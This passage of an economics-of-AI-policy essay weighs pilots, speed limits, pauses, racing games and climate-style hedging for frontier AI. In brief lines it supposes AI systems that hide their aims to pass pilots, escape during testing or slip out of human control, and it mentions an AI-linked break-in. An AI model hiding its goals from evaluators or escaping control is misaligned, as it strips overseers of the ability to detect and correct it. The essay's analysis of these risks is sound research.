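A company can also run a pilot, which falls between holding back and full deployment. The original deployment example, with a 0.8 chance of gaining 10 per period and a 0.2 chance of losing 30, shows what a pilot can be worth. If only use reveals the harm, a company that holds back for a year learns nothing, and its best plan is worth 2. Deploying irreversibly at once is worth 4, so in this case it is better than waiting.

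Suppose the company instead deploys at a tenth of full scale, and that this is enough to reveal any harm. The pilot is irreversible too, so the company can't withdraw it later. It earns an average of 0.2 in the first year. In the second year the company expands if the system is safe, which is worth 8 on average, and otherwise suffers a tenth of the full harm, an expected loss of 0.6. The total is

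0.2 + 8 − 0.6 = 7.6.

This is almost as good as the 8 the company could get if it could learn the truth from research without using the AI. But if people can detect the harm only at full scale, the company learns nothing from the pilot.

| First-period choice | Time alone reveals harm | A small pilot reveals harm | Only full-scale use reveals harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Pilot at a tenth of full scale | 7.6 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
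| Deploy fully, irreversibly | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the last column, full deployment reveals the harm, but by then nobody can undo it. Full deployment is the best choice there only because the system is beneficial on average. If the system were harmful on average, the company should not deploy it at all.

Most pilots would reveal some harms and miss others. If a pilot exposes a harmful system with probability r, it is worth 2.2 + 5.4r, which is more than deploying at once if r is above a third. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. This advice works only if small experiments are more informative than they are in Gans's own model, where a pilot at a tenth of full scale has a one-in-ten chance of revealing harm. With r at 0.1, the pilot is worth about 2.7. Under the model's assumption, the company does best to deploy at two-thirds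 of full scale, which is worth about 4.7 but is too large to be a small experiment.

AI pilots may do better than that, because copies of a model share their flaws. A few thousand copies doing varied and difficult work might expose most of the faults that a single copy can have. They would not expose problems that arise when millions of copies interact, or when companies have dismissed the staff who used to check the work. A system that hid its aims would also pass, so a clean pilot is weak evidence that any of these dangers is absent.

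A pilot can also teach a company how to use a technology profitably. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the skill it builds is worth more than the pilot costs. This may be a good reason for a company to run one, but a regulator can't use that comparison to judge the danger to other people.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) make pilots part of the law. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must test it in a restricted setting. After the test, the regulator either allows the release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm. A tax equal to the expected harm would not work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what they expect.

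### A speed limit for both kinds of learning

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. At each date, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale it back down. The company and the regulator both learn more as the scale increases and as time passes, and the two sources of learning can interact. For instance, a side effect might appear only after many people have used a system for several years. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may care less about harm to others or gain more than society does when things go well.

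Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale at each date. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it were in charge of the technology, given what it knows at that date. The company may choose any scale up to the cap. The cap rises or stays where it is as evidence comes in, but it can't fall below the scale already reached, because scaling up can't be undone.

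Suppose the company in the deployment example bears only a third of any harm, and the smallest pilot that can show whether deployment is harmful is a tenth of full scale. Deploying fully at once is worth 12 to the company and running the pilot first is worth 8.4, so the company would deploy at once, which is worth 4 to society. A regulator can raise society's expected value to 7.6 by limiting deployment to a tenth of full scale this year and lifting the limit next year if no harm appears.

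The limit works even better if the company privately knows whether the system is harmful. The company would not run the pilot with a harmful system, because it would lose money, so society's expected value would rise to 8.8. In the model, a company that stays below the limit never leaves society worse off on average than the regulator's own plan would. This is because the company is more willing than society to take risks, so when it holds back, society has at least as much reason to hold back.

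This is the basis of Koh and Sanguanmoo's worst-case guarantee. Society does at least as well as if the regulator itself had steered the technology, whatever else the company knows and however much it likes risk, within the limits of the model. No other policy can guarantee more, because the company might know no more than the regulator.

The speed limit is also time-consistent, meaning the regulator never has reason to abandon it for another policy later, whatever the company has done. A scheme that rewarded the company for scaling up towards the cap, for example, could offer the same guarantee, but the regulator would later want to stop the rewards because they would encourage the company to continue when its private evidence gave it reason to stop. If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that offers the guarantee and is time-consistent.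 Time consistency is useful for AI because companies may doubt that a government will carry out a plan it announced years earlier.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), studies the case where learning comes only from scaling up and explains why a hard cap can be safer than a tax. The worst case for most taxes is a long period without bad news, in which the company becomes just optimistic enough to continue while a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. A tax high enough to stop the company at one level of optimism may be too low at the next, and society's losses can be arbitrarily large, whereas a cap stops the company however optimistic it has become.

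The guarantee does not protect against the regulator's mistakes. If the regulator's tests have a flaw it does not suspect, it will raise the cap after each clean result, as the policy requires. The regulator must also be able to measure how far the company has scaled up and to enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to monitor them.

They also comment on the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In June 2026 they wrote that this seemed premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from further scaling. The first reason is weak, since a few years without such harm prove little, and the Hugging Face break-in came a month after they wrote. The second is better, because much of what researchers know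 about dangerous behaviour comes from models newer than GPT-4, although a six-month pause might have delayed that knowledge by only about six months.

### Danger that arrives late

Even full-scale use may not reveal a danger straight away. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) study a planner who increases something risky, such as greenhouse gases in the atmosphere or the number of people with an infection. Passing some unknown level triggers a catastrophe, which happens only after a random delay. The planner sees the catastrophe but not the moment it was triggered.

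At any date, therefore, a catastrophe may already be on its way. Liski and Salanié call the probability that one is the "legacy of the past". It falls while the planner stays at levels already tried and no catastrophe occurs, and it rises again with new increases.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each expansion of AI use has a 20 percent chance of triggering a catastrophe if earlier ones have not, and that a triggered catastrophe has a 50 percent chance of happening each year. After one expansion and three quiet years, the legacy (the chance that a catastrophe has been triggered but has not yet happened) is 3 percent. If people instead expand at the start of each of the three years, it is 20 percent. Neither case has had a catastrophe, so a regulator who only counts years without one would miss most of the risk from rapid recent growth.

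The right response to a high legacy depends on whether restraint can still limit the damage. Liski and Salanié compare the level of risky activity at which the planner would stop experimenting if results were immediate with the level it would aim for if a catastrophe were certain to come. If the second level is higher, restraint does little good, and a high legacy is a reason to experiment more and enjoy the benefits while they last. If it is lower, the planner should be more cautious when the legacy is high. It may then cut back sharply, wait while the legacy falls, and later return to the old level or exceed it. In a pandemic, this could mean an early lockdown followed by a period when the government lets infections rise.

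For AI, the fatalistic advice follows only if cutting back would do little to reduce the harm from a catastrophe already under way. This may be true of an AI system that people can no longer control. It is much less plausible for hacking or for failures in systems that companies can still switch off, because deploying fewer systems would reduce the damage. Someone who thinks restraint still helps could support a pause after a burst of rapid deployment and further expansion a few years later without changing their values or their view of the technology.

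Delays in harm appearing also affect how to design a pilot. If only a quarter of harmful systems cause visible harm within a year, a one-year pilot in the deployment example is worth about 3.6, less than the 4 from deploying at once. The company would have to run the pilot for longer before expanding, because a larger pilot would not help if the harm takes time to appear.

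## When in AI development to stop and do safety research

Developers have long argued for building the next model on the grounds that some of AI's dangers may be impossible to learn about without building it. That possibility also affects when a pause would be most useful. If the pause comes too early, researchers study systems that may have little in common with the dangerous ones, but if it comes too late, they must work while a dangerous system is already running.

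### Building in order to learn

Developers have argued for years that they can learn about AI safety by releasing models in steps. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in four sizes over nine months in 2019, and in early 2023 it said that gradual releases gave society time to adapt. Anthropic argued in March 2023 that the most serious safety problems might arise only in systems close to human ability, so safety researchers needed access to frontier models. Stronger models can also do some of the research, as they did in the project where Anthropic's models far outperformed two human researchers.

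Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a newer version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. On this view, studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, he argues, and an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

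Amodei's policy advice also changed during 2026. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* favoured limited rules while people learned whether the evidence supported stronger ones. By June, he thought that evidence had arrived, and *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous releases. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but said developers had to slow down.

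Critics object that a developer can use this argument to justify every next step. In 2023 companies said they needed frontier models to study safety, and now Amodei says those models were too weak to justify a pause. Someone in 2029 could say the same about the models of 2026. The comparison with bacteria is also less discouraging than it sounds, because some knowledge from simple systems carries over to complex ones. Biologists used the bacterium *E. coli* to work out much of the genetic code, which humans share.

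Amodei does not use the argument to justify every step. The September essay says current models are already worth slowing down to study. But the November essay says only that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, and does not say what evidence would show this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. To judge whether another step is worthwhile, people need to compare what it would teach them with the danger it would add.

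### Running a model and building a stronger one

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes this comparison in a model of a developer that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The hazard rate is

[h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S),

where F is the capability of the best model and v is how fast it is rising. The state hazard, h(F), is the monthly danger of running a model with that capability. It adds up for as long as the model runs. The step hazard, k(F), is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It adds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves both hazards.

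Slowing down therefore adds months of state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged, unless people learn something in the extra time. Suppose a developer faces a state hazard of 0.02 a month and a total step hazard of 0.24 on the way to its next major system. If the work takes 12 months, the hazards add up to 0.48 and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.48), or 38 percent. If it takes 24 months and nobody learns anything, the hazards add up to 0.72 and the probability is 51 percent. The slower schedule is safer only if the extra knowledge cuts the combined hazard of 0.72 by more than a third. Halving it would lower the probability to 30 percent.

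A full pause can be an exception because computing power keeps growing while the developer waits, so the developer can later move through the most dangerous levels faster. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. But Gan assumes that the danger of a step doesn't depend on how fast the developer takes it. If rushed steps are more dangerous, the computing power that builds up during the pause could make the pause harmful.

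### Gan's scenario

The main inputs to Gan's scenario are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, rather than estimates from data. The scenario starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control.

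The AI Futures Project also judged that a system of outside assessors and risk limits could lower that probability to about 40 percent. Gan models this system as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that, for the pause to have that effect, a month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share of computing power would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan calls this the fitted productivity. Nobody has measured the actual productivity, so Amodei's claim about an extra year or two also depends on an unknown number.

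A regulator in the model promises that the hazard from each of three companies will never exceed about 1.6 percent a month. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be 57 times the combined limit for the three companies. To meet that limit, safety knowledge, S, must reach ln 57, or about 4.05. At the fitted productivity, this takes at least 17.2 months, even with all computing power devoted to safety.

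The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If the productivity of safety research is less than 0.57 (17.2 / 30) times the fitted value, no policy can keep both promises. The true minimum is higher, because this calculation leaves no computing power for developing the final system.

Gan proposes spending the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then following the full-speed development path. By then computing power has quadrupled, so the same development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This policy keeps both promises if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't settle whether any policy could.

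| Policy | Productivity relative to the fitted value | Probability of catastrophe | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | 75% | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
| The same policy | 1 | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then divide spare computing power between safety and customers | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

The five-year loss of 13 percent understates the difficulty. Customers would receive nothing for the first 30 months, and the loss looks small only because services become much more valuable later. A company that relies on customers to pay for its computing contracts could hardly accept this without outside money. The last policy in the table loses much less, but the promises are kept under it only if research productivity is at least the fitted value.

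The results also depend heavily on the judgments behind them. If the assessors would lower the risk only to 60 percent instead of 40, refitting the model gives a minimum of about 31.5 months of safety research, more than the 30 available. Someone who puts the full-speed risk at 10 percent, on the other hand, and keeps the same monthly limit, needs research to be only about a fifth as productive as the fitted value. (When Gan assumes a lower risk, the limit falls in proportion, so the 0.57 does not change.)

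### When a later pause is better

For a short pause, the total hazard avoided per month is

m × A − w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained per month, A is the hazard still ahead and w is the hazard of running the current model. This version assumes that development afterwards repeats the path it would have taken. At the start of Gan's scenario, the result is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It falls as development advances, because less hazard lies ahead and the current model is more dangerous. By month 15.9 a pause with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good.

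A later pause can still be better if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if knowledge from early models loses value for later ones. The benefit of waiting must outweigh the protection people went without before the pause, plus any extra hazard during it.

Suppose the first half of development has a hazard of 0.2 and the second half 1.0. A pause at the start cuts both by 40 percent but adds a hazard of 0.01 while it lasts, so it lowers the total hazard by 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.01 = 0.47. A pause halfway through cuts the second half's hazard by 50 percent but adds 0.05, so it lowers the total by 0.45, which makes the early pause slightly better. If studying the stronger model let researchers cut the second half's hazard by 60 percent, the later pause would lower the total by 0.55 and be the better choice.

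Gan runs the full comparison for a 12-month pause in which the developer moves its capability research budget to safety.

| Research productivity at the end of the period | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in probability, starting at once | Fall in probability, starting in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
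| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Tripling research productivity does not by itself justify waiting. Waiting until month 9 is better only if half of the early knowledge also loses its value, and even then by just 3 points. This weakens the argument for building first in this scenario, though a much larger rise in productivity could favour a later date. The scenario also begins with an AI that has already automated software engineering, so it cannot show whether a pause in 2023 would have been premature.

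### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He counts only their own years of life, adjusted in some versions for quality. In his analysis, they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If its launch fails, everyone dies. If it succeeds, medicine keeps their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years.

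In a choice between launching now and never, launching gives a longer expected life if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

where p is the chance of catastrophe. This is true for any p below about 97 percent. If a successful launch would add only 20 years, the cutoff falls to 33 percent.

Postponing the launch gives safety researchers time to lower the risk, but about 2.5 percent of people die each year in the meantime. In the simplest version, without discounting, it is worth waiting until the risk has fallen to

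p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (r + m₀),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r is 0.105 and p* is 18.6 percent. A launch that starts with a 20 percent risk should then wait 8 months, and one that starts with a 50 percent risk should wait 9.4 years.

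Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress change over time. Progress is moderate until artificial general intelligence (AGI) is ready to deploy, and speeds up sharply once researchers can test the real system and use its abilities in their work. In the main examples, the risk falls by 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI is ready, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for five more years, and 2 percent a year after that.

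Short, late pauses do better than long, early ones. Pausing for 1.3 years once AGI is ready would lower a 20 percent risk to about 10.5 percent. The same pause before AGI, when safety progress cuts the risk by 5 percent a year, would lower it only to 18.7 percent. An early pause would have to last nearly 13 years to lower the risk as much as the late one, and about 27 percent of people would die in that time.

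The paper sums up its advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause. In one example, AGI is five years away and safety progress before then is 5 percent a year. If the initial risk is 20 percent, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately if possible and then pause for 1.3 years. But if the initial risk is 80 percent, the best plan is to take the full five years and then pause for 2.2.

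Safety tests can let developers adjust this waiting time. In Bostrom's model, when the initial risk was unknown but tests gave some information about it, the best policy was to launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones. Testing raised the expected value in all eight versions of the model and shortened the average wait in four.

The paper makes no policy recommendation, and Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. For instance, an early pause that seemed pointless could make people less willing to pause later, and a national pause could push development into the military or to less careful countries. A pause in which the leading company uses up part of its lead avoids many of these problems, but that lead may be only a few months.

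### What the life-years leave out

These calculations do not count future generations. If only humanity's survival counted, and other dangers carried an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, the best wait would be about 29 years instead of 8 months. This again assumes that safety work lowers a 20 percent risk by 10 percent a year. Most of the urgency in Bostrom's model therefore comes from the deaths of people alive today.

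The mathematician Olle Häggström calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit objected that, besides years of life, existing people want happy lives for their children and don't want the world to end. Oliver Habryka added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that the view was one part of a more complex ethics, worth studying separately, and that he would not endorse it all things considered. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but it also means that the conclusion by itself is a poor basis for policy.

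In a footnote, Bostrom says that p can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple formula would then justify a launch that killed 96 percent of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each, which few people would accept.

The assumption that the AI system itself is dangerous only at launch matters more for the timing of a pause. In one version, death rates rise once AGI is ready, which shortens the best pause, but hurrying to reach AGI still carries no danger of its own. Gan's model counts the state hazard of every running system and the step hazard of every advance, whether or not customers can use it. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence for Gan's approach, since the model behind most of it was still unreleased. If an AI system can escape during testing, the danger begins before the late pause.

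## How rivals shrink the value of waiting

The examples so far mostly assumed that a company that waited could still deploy later, but a rival can take that chance away. In the original deployment example, deploying at once is worth 4, and waiting a year to learn whether the system is safe is worth 8. Suppose a rival will deploy the same system this year with probability q and otherwise never will, and that whoever deploys first takes the whole market. If a harmful system hurts only the company that deploys it, waiting is worth 8(1 − q), so the company should deploy at once if q is above a half.

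The case for waiting is weaker still if the harm falls on both companies. A company that waits while its rival deploys then gets no benefit and an expected loss of 0.2 × 60 = 12 over the two years. Waiting is worth

8(1 − q) − 12q = 8 − 20q,

which is less than 4 once q is above 20 percent.

### Preemption games

Economists use "preemption" to mean moving early to forestall a rival. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models two firms that could each adopt a new technology. Each wants to adopt just before the other, which pushes the first adoption earlier until going first is worth no more than going second. But if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms can wait for the late adoption that suits them best.

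A lead can also end a race. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a firm with a tiny head start can sometimes preempt its rivals, depending on whether they can leapfrog it. AI companies have overtaken one another often enough that a small lead is unlikely to end their race.

Option games add uncertainty about what the technology is worth. This uncertainty makes waiting more valuable, while the presence of a rival makes it less valuable, and either effect can be larger. In a 2002 model by the economist Helen Weeds, both firms delay investing when uncertainty is high enough. In these games, however, a firm can lose no more than its own investment.

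### When a shared danger cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* replaces that limited loss with a catastrophe that hits both rivals equally. Let V be the value of the technology, I the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe and D the cost of a catastrophe to each side. The follower gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

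follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

Each side wants to lead once the leader's payoff is higher. The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines and cancels out, which leaves

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π].

If I is 10, π is 0.8 and the follower gets nothing, each side will deploy once V is above 12.5, whether D is 100 or 1,000. With D at 100, the leader expects a net gain only if V is above 37.5, and the two sides together expect one only if V is above 62.5. With D at 1,000, those thresholds rise to 262.5 and 512.5. A greater danger therefore widens the range of V in which a rational leader deploys at an expected loss.

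The loss D cancels out only if it is the same for both sides and the system is equally likely to be safe whoever deploys it and whenever they do. If a company gives its own system an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 percent, leading is worth an extra 0.1 × D. A larger D then speeds up the race. It would slow down a company that thought its rival was more careful, but AI companies rarely say their rivals are more careful than they are.

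The cancellation also requires that the rival is certain to deploy if the company waits. In the opening example, deploying first is then better by 16, however large the harm. But if the rival might hold back, a larger harm favours waiting. With a yearly harm of H, waiting is better when q, the probability that the rival deploys if the company waits, is below (H − 20)/(H + 20). This threshold is 20 percent for a harm of 30, 50 percent for 60 and 88 percent for 300.

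A 2025 RAND study found that rivals' shared fear of misaligned AI can keep them from racing if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of going first. In the study, players choose whether to race, whereas *Strategic Preemption* assumes the race is already under way. The dispute is therefore largely about whether a rival would also hold back if one side did.

### When rivals can respond to each other

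Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that watch each other. Each advances at a fixed speed until it chooses to stop for good. The hazard rate of a catastrophe depends on how far the leading firm has gone, and it falls to zero once both firms have stopped. A catastrophe ends both firms' profits.

A firm gains from going further as long as this raises its profits by a larger proportion than the hazard rate. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where the proportional rise in profits equals the hazard rate for firms with equal technology, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will stop too. In one illustrative example, this limit is a technology level of 3.5, compared with 1.0 if the firms did not compete for market share. Doubling the hazard rate lowers the limit from 3.5 to 1.7, so a greater danger does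 shorten the race here.

Two AI executives described their position roughly this way at Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

The result changes if news of a stop arrives late and each firm suspects that the other will never stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with an average delay of two years, both firms race until catastrophe if each thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that the other is rational. Between 9 and 17 percent, stopping at once and racing for ever are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing course alone. At 50 percent, the chance that two rational firms race for ever is at most 4 percent.

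The example requires so little trust because it assumes a hazard rate of 1 a year, which means a 63 percent chance of catastrophe in the first year. With a hazard rate of 0.05, a discount rate of 5 percent and smaller effects on profits, firms need about 44 percent trust before there is any equilibrium other than racing for ever. Faster detection can backfire when trust is low, because each firm then loses less by continuing until it has proof that the other has stopped.

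In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again, and existing systems can stay dangerous during a pause. Safety knowledge advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed, and the danger arises only when the leading firm gets ahead of it. In this model, firms pace by keeping level with it. Let a be the rate at which a firm's progress at top speed raises its own profits, and b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the hazard rate λ is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety, then

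pacing is an equilibrium if λ ≥ (1 − g)(a − b),

racing for ever is an equilibrium if λ ≤ (1 − g)a.

Two firms that pace together give up profit growth of (1 − g)(a − b), while a firm that paces alone gives up (1 − g)a. When the benefit of pacing falls between these two amounts, each firm paces if it expects the other to, and the threat of an endless race can keep both pacing.

Companies also run new models internally before outsiders see them, so a cheat has time to build a lead. In the table, a is set at 20 percent a year, b at 10 percent, g at one half and the discount rate at 30 percent.

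| Yearly hazard rate when ahead of safety | Equilibria if progress is visible | Longest secrecy at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Racing only | None |
| 6% | Racing or pacing | 10.5 months |
| 9% | Racing or pacing | 6.1 years |
| Over 10% | Pacing, but not endless racing | Any |

In the first row, firms race despite a 4 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, which most people would find intolerable, because they count only their own lost profits. Faster safety research would help. If g were 0.9, pacing could hold at a hazard rate of only 1 percent.

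### What a common rule could change

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much danger comes from racing. In the scenario, three companies each choose how much of their computing power to use for capability research. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all three stand to gain. The scenario uses the same transition as Gan's study of pauses and the same value for the productivity of safety research, which has not been measured.

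The racing figures are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent are the same judgments as in that study. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. The other rows follow from the model.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
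| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Separate choices, but no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |

The common rule is the single research share that maximizes the companies' joint payoff, ignoring losses to anyone else. Under this rule, delaying another month is worthwhile if it removes at least 0.25 percentage points of cumulative hazard. For a company racing its rivals, the delay must remove at least 8.3 points, because the company counts only a third of the hazard it adds and would fall behind by waiting.

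If the assumed racing risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. That is a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69, but the risk after coordination is similar. Someone who doubts the 75 percent figure can therefore still accept that racing adds a great deal of risk. The model cannot support that conclusion for someone who puts the racing risk below about 12 percent, because no contest in the model would then make companies race at the assumed speed.

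Restraint by one company achieves much less. If only one company adopts the 0.06 percent share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but it doesn't limit speed. Gan finds that even if every company used 25 percent of its computing power for safety, racing would carry a 54 percent risk, compared with 4 percent under a common rule.

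### What a lead can buy

A company or country that is ahead can wait for a while without losing its place. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a follower six months behind that gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has fewer new ideas to copy and needs 12 months to catch up. The leader could spend that year on safety research. But in the same model, a risk limit on the leading country alone lowers the danger from its own systems and raises the global risk, because it slows the leader late, when the follower can catch up and have very capable systems too.

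Some evidence suggests that people use a lead this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, but unsafe choices added to the player's risk of a setback. Players who were behind, or whose opponent had just chosen the unsafe option, tended to take more risks, and those who were ahead took fewer. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference. The finding about leads is tentative because it came from an exploratory analysis and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions. The experiment also did not test the cancellation argument, because a player's unsafe choices added only to their own risk.

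Some benefits of waiting also reach rivals. If a company pauses and publishes what it learns about safety, rivals that never paused can make their systems safer too. This makes the pause more valuable to the world, but it also lets each company hope that another will pause instead. When a harm is limited and falls on whoever deploys, a company that waits can also learn from its rival's mistakes, but this doesn't protect it from a catastrophe that hits everyone.

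### What rivals would have to see

Two rivals can wait together only if each can detect the other's cheating in time to respond. Watching the other's product releases is not enough, because the dangerous progress may be internal. Outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the time that such progress stays secret. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal for a pause between countries, each side would declare its computing power, let inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and train models only in audited facilities.

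Seeing a rival's progress can also make a country rush. *Strategic Preemption* predicts that verification eases a race while both sides are far from the finish. But a country that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system first, unless it expects a share of the benefits.

The time available to respond to cheating shrinks during a pause, because computing power keeps growing and lets a cheating country advance faster. In Gan's main example, a follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause but only 5.7 months two years later. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring as this time shrinks, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These limits depend on assumed national payoffs, but both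 are shorter than the five-year pause the AI Futures Project proposes.

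## Near-term hedging in climate models

A country that can count on an agreement with its rival for only two or three years still has to decide how much precaution to take in that time. Climate economists have studied a similar decision since about 1990. They calculate how far to cut emissions over the next ten to thirty years, given that people will know more by the end of that time and can then change course. They usually arrive at a hedging strategy between full precaution and none.

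### Adding a decision tree to a climate model

The calculations use integrated assessment models, which describe the economy and the climate in one set of equations. Nordhaus's DICE is the best known. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which awarded Nordhaus the economics prize in 2018, he started from Robert Solow's theory of economic growth and added the natural processes through which growth changes the climate.

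In simplified form, the economy produces output Y and emits

E = σ(1 − μ)Y,

where σ is emissions per unit of output and μ is the share of emissions that policy removes. Emissions add to the carbon dioxide in the air, which slowly warms the planet by T degrees. Both the warming and the cuts use up some output, so people have

Y × [1 − damage(T) − cost(μ)]

left to consume or invest. Their investment helps to determine the next period's output, and the cycle repeats. The model finds the path of μ, over a century or more, that gives people the most discounted well-being.

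Damage usually grows faster than warming. If damage were 0.25 percent of output times the square of warming in degrees Celsius, warming known to be 3°C would cost 2.25 percent of output, but an even chance of 2°C or 4°C would cost 2.5 percent on average. Uncertainty can therefore justify larger emissions cuts even if nobody expects to learn more. According to Ha-Duong, Nordhaus found in 1994 that adding uncertainty to the DICE model raised the optimal emissions cuts by about half.

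Standard climate-policy models fix the whole policy path at the start. Parson and Karwat (2011), in *Sequential Climate Change Policy*, point out that this prevents planners from learning and changing the plan. To study hedging, modellers add a decision tree. It begins with one near-term choice, which must be the same for every possible state of the world. At a set date the planner learns the true state, and the tree divides into branches, each with its own best policy. The modeller solves the branches first and then finds the near-term choice with the lowest expected cost across all of them.

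Suppose, with invented figures, that a government can cut emissions by x units now at a cost of x². Later it learns whether it needs a cut of 10 units or none at all. If it needs 10, catching up costs another k(10 − x)², where k is higher the more slowly the economy can change. If p is the probability that it needs the cut, the government should minimize

x² + p × k × (10 − x)²,

which gives x = 10pk / (1 + pk).

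| Cost of catching up (k) | Chance of needing the cut | Best cut now if the need is certain | Best cut now under uncertainty | Expected value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.0 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 50% | 5.0 | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 10% | 8.0 | 2.9 | 20.6 |
| 4 | 50% | 8.0 | 6.7 | 26.7 |

The last column is the difference in expected cost between act-then-learn and learn-then-act. In the third row, a government that has to act first has an expected cost of 28.6. If it knew the truth at the start, it would spend nothing in nine cases out of ten and 80 in the other, for an expected cost of 8, so knowing at the start is worth 20.6.

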